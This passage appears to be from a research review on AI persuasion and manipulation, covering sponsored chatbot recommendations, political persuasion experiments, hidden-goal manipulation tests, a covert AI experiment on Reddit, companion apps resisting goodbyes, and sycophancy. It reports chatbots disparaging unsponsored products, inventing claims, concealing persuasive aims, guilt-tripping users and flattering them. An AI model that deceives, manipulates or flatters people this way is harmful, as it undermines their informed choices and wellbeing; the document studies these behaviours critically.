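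Even a fall of 12 points would leave nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book, compared with the one in five who would do so by chance. The label did not change the chatbot's behaviour, and it marked only the promoted book, not the unfair remarks about the other four. A more specific notice might work better, such as a statement above each reply that the shop has told the chatbot to speak less warmly of books without a sponsor. The researchers did not test such a notice, and shops are unlikely to add one voluntarily.

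Users can also get around the sponsorship with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on 12 models and added several such requests. The best one, asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table makes it harder for the chatbot to leave out a flight's price. But asking for one helps only people who suspect a problem, and a shop could instruct its chatbot to leave the best alternatives out of the table.

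### Keeping payment out of the answer

A stronger rule would forbid companies from letting payment affect what a chatbot recommends or how it describes the options. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring shops to separate recommendations from commercial aims, or limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. Their data support separating recommendations from commercial aims more than they support labels, since nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. OpenAI has adopted such a rule for ChatGPT, which suggests that the rule is compatible with a large advertising business. But a company can change its own rule, and a law would hold its competitors to the same standard.

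It is hard to decide what counts as payment. An outside advertiser's fee clearly does, but a commission on each sale, a shop's higher profit on its own brand or a share in the publisher would give the same motive, and a ban limited to adverts would miss them. A company could also bias the assistant without writing any instruction. If engineers trained a shopping assistant to increase sales of profitable goods, it could learn to disparage the alternatives, and an inspector reading the system prompt would find nothing wrong.

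Existing law covers some of this conduct. A chatbot that invents an award for a sponsored book is making a false advertising claim, and one that presents itself as impartial while its operator is paid to favour a product may be deceptive too. It is less clear whether describing a rival book without enthusiasm breaks any rule, though this was among the tactics most closely linked to people choosing sponsored books.

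### A duty of loyalty

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a chatbot designed to behave like a trusted adviser should meet a standard similar to a fiduciary's. In law, a fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interests because that person depends on their expertise, as a client depends on a lawyer. The central duty is loyalty, which forbids the adviser to profit at the client's expense without the client's consent.

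Under this duty, a chatbot that recommends small-business loans would have to disclose that payday lenders fund its maker. If the conflict of interest was serious enough, the company would have to remove it or have the chatbot decline to advise. Erickson would require disclosure whenever a reasonable person would think the chatbot was compromised by its owners, finances or politics. The duty would also cover privacy and bar companies from keeping people talking when this harms their well-being.

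One objection to a duty of loyalty is that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't offer guidance on every part of a person's life, and that in practice the duty would fall on the companies that make and run chatbots. Those companies may call the duty unworkable, but law firms and medical practices manage under similar ones. Another objection is that a loyal chatbot would be overprotective and refuse, for example, to recommend a vape. Erickson thinks it should explain the risks and still answer, but admits that the line between preventing harm and overriding a person's wishes is hard to draw.

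For shopping, a duty of loyalty has an advantage over a label because it covers everything the chatbot does. Warning a reader off a suitable book because its publisher hadn't paid would be disloyal, even if the sponsored book carried a label. But Erickson would let companies deal with many conflicts by disclosing them, and in the book experiment, disclosure left most of the persuasion in place. Companies can also easily get formal consent, since few people read the terms they accept. A workable version would probably have to ban some conflicts and keep disclosure for minor ones.

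The duty also fits some chatbots better than others. People do not expect a shop assistant to send them to a cheaper shop, and few would expect it of a bookseller's branded chatbot. They have better reason to expect loyalty from a general assistant that helps with their health, taxes and marriage as well as shopping.

### Audits from outside

Someone has to check that companies follow these rules, and individual users are badly placed to do so. A shopper who gets a long, enthusiastic description of one book can't tell whether the shop wanted to sell it or it suited the request. An auditor could tell by repeating the request many times while randomly changing which book was sponsored, as Salvi and colleagues did. Any consistent difference in how the assistant presented sponsored books would then have to come from the sponsorship.

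Such an audit could catch even the concealed version. Few users noticed the pattern, but it was obvious across several hundred conversations. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 29 words longer than its descriptions of other books, compared with 67 words longer when it persuaded openly. Hedging was still 38 percentage points more common for the other books.

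The auditor would need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. Outsiders can send a chatbot thousands of test questions, but they may not know which products have sponsors. They also can't move sponsorship from one product to another, so they would struggle to show that the chatbot praised a product because of its sponsorship rather than its merits.

OpenAI is developing checks on its adverts with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the checks cover "brand suitability", meaning whether a conversation is a suitable place for an advertiser's name to appear. These checks protect the advertiser. An audit for users would test whether ChatGPT's answer about meal kits changes when a meal-kit company pays OpenAI.

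## Political persuasion and harmful manipulation in controlled experiments

People usually hold firmer views on immigration or a presidential candidate than on an e-book they are choosing, so politics is a harder test of whether a chatbot can change minds. Since late 2024, researchers have tested this on about 100,000 people. The chatbots usually shifted opinions, often by more than campaign adverts do. A chatbot that persuades people is not always manipulating them, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect would carry over to a real election.

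### The largest study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants had to exchange at least two messages and could send up to ten. They sent seven on average, over nine minutes.

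The researchers compared these people with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

Persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who had argued with a chatbot about a congestion charge ended at 58 on average and the control group ended at 49. The effect would be 9 points. Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people a long way, so this does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

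The chatbot versions in the study had an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

### Size, training, prompts and personal data

The experiments were large enough to separate several things that might make a chatbot persuasive.

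| What the researchers compared | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 with GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, for freely available models | 2.32 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Extra training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
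| A prompt to use facts and evidence, with a prompt just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same extra training, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19-point gain the researchers would expect from a model with 100 times the computing power.

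The most effective form of persuasion training used a second model, called a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one, a process close to the feedback loop that Rosenberg warned about. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

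Personal information made the models at most one point more persuasive, much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its general ones. But a chatbot without a profile can still respond to whatever the user types, so these results measure only what the profile adds. Neither study tested the kind of profile Rosenberg has in mind, a record of which arguments had worked on the same person before.

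### More facts and more mistakes

The prompts in the large study covered eight approaches to persuasion. Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that campaigners admire did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to reflect on their own experiences.

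Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between versions of the chatbot. The team did not vary the number of claims on its own, so some of the effect may come from other features that changed with it, such as longer replies.

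Many of those claims were wrong. Another language model with web search checked 466,769 of them and rated 81% accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the prompt asked for facts, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version also made fewer accurate claims than its less persuasive predecessor.

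The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average version made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps the false claims appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts about bus fares, for example, runs out of accurate ones.

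Persuading people with factual claims is normally respectable, because they can weigh the claims and disagree. Weighing 22 claims in nine minutes is harder, especially when nothing distinguishes the false ones from the true ones.

### Voters in three countries

A vote is probably harder to change than an opinion about bus fares. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change votes during real election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 US presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the chatbots to be polite and stick to facts.

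The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, though other accounts put the shift at 1.5 points. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, at up to 10 points among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author on this study and the British one, said that roughly one in ten participants in those two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. About a third of the shift in preferences remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai.

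The chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates than for left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai warn of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", in comments quoted by Nature Asia (2025). A company could therefore run the same chatbot under the same rules for every party and still misinform some voters more than others.

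### Chatbots compared with campaign adverts

Lin and colleagues found larger effects than political video adverts usually have, but the figures for adverts came from earlier studies with different participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots and a campaign video in the same experiment. In August 2025, some participants discussed with a chatbot whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched either a 30-to-60-second campaign video in which a person argued for the policy or an unrelated video. Talking to a chatbot increased the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and watching the campaign video by 13.5.

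On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advert's was 5.9. The advert's figure is an estimate that the researchers carried over from an earlier study, because a fault had left their own video blank. (None of these results is comparable with the British ones, which measure the average movement on a scale and not the share of people in favour.)

The comparison favours the chatbots in that they wrote a median of 614 words to each person, which takes longer to read than the video takes to watch. An advert can also reach someone who would never start a conversation about college fees.

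Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. No chatbot refused to argue its side in the first experiment. The researchers also reused the British team's prompt telling models to use facts and evidence, which made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but OpenAI's models considerably less so. GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

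An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments, however, found that conversation added 3 to 4 points, an effect that a smaller study could easily miss. The British experiments are the better evidence on this question, though only for British adults and the models of early 2025.

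### DeepMind's nine experiments

These studies mainly measured whether people changed their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also examines whether the chatbot used unfair means. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that a person can examine.

They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a chatbot tries to manipulate someone, because the attempt does not respect the person's right to think the matter through. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and leaves the person worse off. A chatbot that frightens a saver into buying a fund has done process harm even if the fund then performs well.

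The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It ran nine experiments, with separate ones on public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants gave an opinion on a 100-point scale and then either talked to the chatbot for at least five turns or turned over a set of information cards. Both the chatbot and the cards favoured one side.

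In the policy experiments, people discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake part of a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the groups, the funds and the supplements, and told participants so at the end.

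The chatbot had two versions, both with a hidden goal. The first was told to use particular manipulative tactics. The second was given no tactics to use, but was told not to deceive people or invent information.

### Tactics and results

To measure process harm, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming an outside group. The chatbot instructed to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without those instructions.

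The researchers recorded whether people changed their beliefs and whether they acted on them. The table shows how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the chatbot or cards favoured, out of those who started on the other side.

| Topic | Information cards | Chatbot without instructions to manipulate | Chatbot with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
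| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the chatbot instructed to manipulate used the tactics more than three times as often as the one without that instruction, but no outcome differed significantly between the two. About 40% of people signed the petition after talking to either chatbot, compared with 34% after reading the cards. About 15% donated in each chatbot group and 12% in the card group, a difference that could be due to chance.

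The two measures may agree more closely on other topics. In the health experiments, the chatbot with instructions to manipulate changed significantly more minds than the other version, and in finance it was better at strengthening people's existing preferences. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the tactics caused those differences.

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The chatbot may have used appeals to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make them look less effective than they are.

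One policy chatbot pressured people far more often than the other but changed only slightly more minds. Measuring only opinions would have missed the difference in pressure, and counting only tactics would have made the chatbot that used less pressure seem fairly harmless. Opinion change and manipulative tactics need separate measures because a chatbot can persuade people without manipulating them, and manipulation can fail.

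The second chatbot, however, concealed its goal, which Carroll and colleagues would probably count as manipulation whatever tactics it used. The eight tactics also do not include inventing statistics, so this test would have missed most of the false claims in the British study. The counts themselves are uncertain, because the language model that made them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human judgements on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

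Results in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were less likely to strengthen an opinion they already held but more likely to sign, seek advice or pay.

### Reasons to expect less in a real campaign

The participants in all these studies had agreed to take part, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues note that most people in their experiments kept talking well beyond the two turns they were paid for, but they still describe people's attention as a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear how many would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot outside an experiment.

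In a hypothetical example, a campaign offers a chatbot to 100,000 of its opponent's supporters, and 2% of them talk to it. If one in ten of those switches, the campaign gains 200 votes. If two-thirds of the switchers drift back within a month, it keeps about 67, which could decide a very close local election but few national ones. The campaign could avoid most of that loss by waiting until the final week before the election to offer the chatbot.

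Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them wary or encouraged them to report the change they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody argued the other side in the experiments. In an election, someone who hears from one party's chatbot will also hear from the other party, the news and their family. If both parties had equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the chatbots would not be equally good, because the best training methods may belong to a few powerful organisations.

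### Influence campaigns that few people noticed

Real attempts to sway opinion with AI have often failed to find an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first group's users seem to have worked for a private company that served provincial governments. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The second group produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping.

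Most of the posts drew little or no response. OpenAI found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond its own accounts on X, and placed both in the lowest category of a scale for such operations. It banned the ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT had also refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

This supports one of the sceptics' claims, that producing persuasive text is much easier than getting people to read it. It is weaker evidence about the experiments, because the campaigns posted short comments and did not hold conversations. Any campaign that stayed hidden would also be missing from the report. OpenAI is hardly neutral about criticism of data centres, and many Americans who complain about their electricity bills have nothing to do with China.

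### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

A covert experiment on Reddit suggests that people will argue with an AI without being paid to, at least if they think it is a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. Some claimed relevant personal experience. One posed as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

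Users of the forum award a mark to any comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after strong protests the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

The draft figures deserve caution, because no journal reviewed them and people on this forum have asked to hear the other side. The comparison with human comments was also unfair in one way, since most people on the forum presumably do not invent a traumatic past to win an argument. That invention made the experiment manipulative by almost any definition, because readers who sensibly gave weight to a survivor's testimony were relying on a lie about who was speaking. A law requiring AI accounts to identify themselves would have covered this case, but the forum already had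 such a rule, and the researchers broke it for months before the moderators found out.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Persuasion by AI can also leave people better informed. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a short conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated more than 99% of them true.

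The chatbot tried to change people's minds and adapted its arguments to each person, as the political chatbots did. The difference was that the evidence supported its claims. A rule against persuasive chatbots would have banned it too, so a good rule has to depend on how a chatbot persuades and whether its claims are true.

### Testing before release

DeepMind used its method on Gemini 3 Pro and published early results when it released the model. Other companies could do the same, since the team has made its materials public. A useful test would have to cover the subjects and countries where people will use the model, because a result for American investors is weak evidence of how the model would affect Indian patients. Companies would also have to repeat the test after large updates. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it less accurate and 3.5 points more persuasive,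 though the model kept the same name.

Tests with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so companies may prefer to simulate the users with another language model. DeepMind also tried this. In simulated policy conversations, the chatbot instructed to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of replies, about twice the rate with real people. A simulated voter also has no beliefs to change, so the method can't measure outcomes.

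A test before release also cannot cover what others do with a model afterwards. The British team's small Llama model would have looked unremarkable until they added the reward model. Nobody has settled how persuasive is too persuasive, so it is hard to say what test result should stop a release.

### Warnings during the conversation

Another possibility is to warn people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could open an explanation. People who got the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position,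 compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

This effect is much larger than the one the "Sponsored" label had on book buyers, perhaps because the warnings explained what the chatbot was doing and why. But the software could label the tactics only because the chatbot reported its plan before each reply, which a dishonest operator's chatbot would not do. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's judgments hardly matched those of either (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). Until detection improves, such warnings will work mainly in experiments and in products whose makers cooperate.

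### Requiring accuracy

Requiring political chatbots to be accurate would address a harm that researchers have clearly measured, and might make the chatbots only slightly less useful. In the British study, extra training on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

For the same reason, the rule would do little to limit persuasion. A chatbot can mislead people by choosing only the true facts that suit its side, as a partisan newspaper does. Someone would also have to decide which political claims are false, and many people would not trust a government or a technology company to do that. It may be more practical to require only that companies publish error rates for political conversations, broken down by the side the chatbot was arguing for. That would expose imbalances like the one Lin and colleagues found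 between candidates.

### Limiting training for persuasion

Lawmakers could also forbid companies from training a chatbot, or choosing its replies, based on how much the replies change users' political opinions. Such a ban would cover the British team's reward model, but not a chatbot with ordinary training that corrects conspiracy theories, as GPT-4 Turbo did.

The ban would not cover training that makes a model more persuasive by accident. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained the newer GPT-4o, so they could not tell whether its extra persuasiveness was a goal or a side effect. The ban would also be hard to enforce against someone with a freely available model and a laptop. The hard part is collecting tens of thousands of conversations in which people reported their opinions before and after each one, but once anyone has built a reward model from them, others can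 copy it.

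## Companion chatbots that keep people talking

A companion chatbot offers an ongoing personal or emotional relationship, whereas the chatbots in the political experiments had a single conversation to change someone's mind. The company behind a companion chatbot often earns more the longer people stay. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai provide friends, partners and fictional characters, and make money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases. Many people use general-purpose chatbots in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly to systems such as ChatGPT.

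### What the apps do when someone says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. A goodbye signals to the software that the user is about to leave and gives it one more chance to reply.

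To find out how companies use the reply to a goodbye, the researchers tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, making small talk for four exchanges and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two people sorted them by hand. The replies came from the real apps, but no human user typed the goodbyes, which the paper's abstract calls "real farewells".

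Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their replies to goodbyes. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, never did so in 200 goodbyes. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
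| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user by the arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the earlier topic | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

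The researchers could not tell from these figures whether developers had told the chatbots to keep users talking or the behaviour had emerged from training. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the possessive replies may have come from characters whose creators wanted them to be possessive.

### Why people stayed

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, leaving out ignoring the goodbye because it was rare. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to send a goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain, friendly goodbye or one of the tactics. Participants could then press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

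The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
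| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best and is the source of the paper's headline claim that such replies increase engagement "by up to 14×". That multiple is large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards. The tactic added 82 seconds and between three and four messages, which is a small imposition on one person but could be worth a lot to an app with millions of users.

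Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a quick rebuke and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people stayed because of "psychological pressure" rather than enjoyment.

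The conversations support this. The researchers read 250 that had continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75.4% of them and replied politely, as they might have to a person, in 42.8%. When Jessie asked one participant "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant answered "You have been more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to come back after 8 p.m.

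The word "pressure" fits the most effective tactic, a promise of "one more thing", less well. Everyone who kept talking after that promise showed curiosity, and only 4.1% reacted negatively. But in a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the promise didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than those who got a plain goodbye. The tactic also worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not depend on a close relationship.

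The main weakness of these experiments is that the software ended the session and told participants to say goodbye, so they had not decided to leave. Someone who needs to sleep or collect a child might ignore Jessie's reply, while someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to resist.

### The tactic that people don't mind

The experiment on leaving the app had 1,137 participants. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect provoked the strongest backlash. People who read them were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressure to respond also made people want to leave the app. The promise of "one more thing" did not significantly worsen any of these measures.

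People recognized at least some of the manipulation in the promise, since they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they didn't hold the promise against the company. It might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye than the one used in this experiment, which was a curt "Okay. That's all for now".

A company that tests different replies and drops those that annoy its customers would therefore drop the arm-grabbing and keep the tactic that works best. A regulator that relies on complaints would rarely hear about that tactic. Its wording is also hard to forbid, because friends say the same thing when parting, and a chatbot that adds "before you go, remember your tablets" is being helpful. To tell manipulation from help, an inspector would have to read what came next or check whether the chatbot had one more thing to say at nearly every goodbye.

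### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A chatbot can also keep people coming back by telling them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Training on people's ratings can produce sycophancy unintentionally, because people tend to like answers that take their side.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's wedding after a quarrel. The chatbot could answer that she was probably hurt, or that he was right to protect himself. If he and thousands of others in similar situations rate the second kind of answer higher, training on those ratings will make it more common.

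*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took their side 51% of the time on average.

The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The two groups described their versions as objective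 or fair about equally often, so many people who got the agreeable version evidently mistook agreement for an impartial opinion.

This experiment can't show that flattery left people worse off than using no chatbot would have, because everyone in the study used one. The other version told people they had behaved unacceptably, which may have lowered their opinion of themselves.

### Comparing flattery with no advice

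*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who got no advice. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with another person. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided alone.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial view than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when they should have moved further apart if the chatbot had hardened their views. In an invented example, people who lean towards keeping their money give away $1 on average and those who lean towards sharing give $5, but after talking to the chatbot they give $1.40 and $4.60. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people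 together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% of them expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart. The likely reason it didn't is that even a slanted answer contains useful facts and some opposing arguments, and that frequent users have learned to discount the flattery.

The two studies are compatible because dividing money in an experiment does not involve a person's pride the way a quarrel with a sister does. Very agreeable advice seems to make people less willing to repair a relationship than critical advice does, while ordinary chatbots seem to improve many everyday decisions. Neither study tested whether someone in a real quarrel does better with an ordinary chatbot or with none.

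### Three or four weeks of conversations

Dependence on a chatbot takes longer to develop than a change of opinion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot.

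By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Their satisfaction seems to have dropped because they compared the people they knew with the chatbot, which they felt understood them almost as well.

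These effects are small, but the chatbots kept no memory between conversations. One that retained details of the user's problems for months would presumably have larger effects. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. This preference may have a limit, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

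Kirk and colleagues studied warmth instead of agreement. Like Yan and colleagues in their work on film recommendations, they found a direction in the internal numbers of a model, in this case a version of Llama. Their direction corresponded to how much the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing simulated feelings or claiming to have had experiences of its own. They added or subtracted this direction while the model wrote its replies.

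The dose, λ, ran from −1 (cold and formal) to 1 (very warm). Each of the 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Psychologists associate this pattern of liking something less but missing it more with dependence. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable improvement in the participants' psychological or social health.

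People became most attached to the moderately warm versions. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately warm (λ = 0.28). Warmth also made people more comfortable sharing personal information, and sympathetic chatbots can exploit that comfort to collect data.

An earlier four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026).

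### Eight states sue OpenAI

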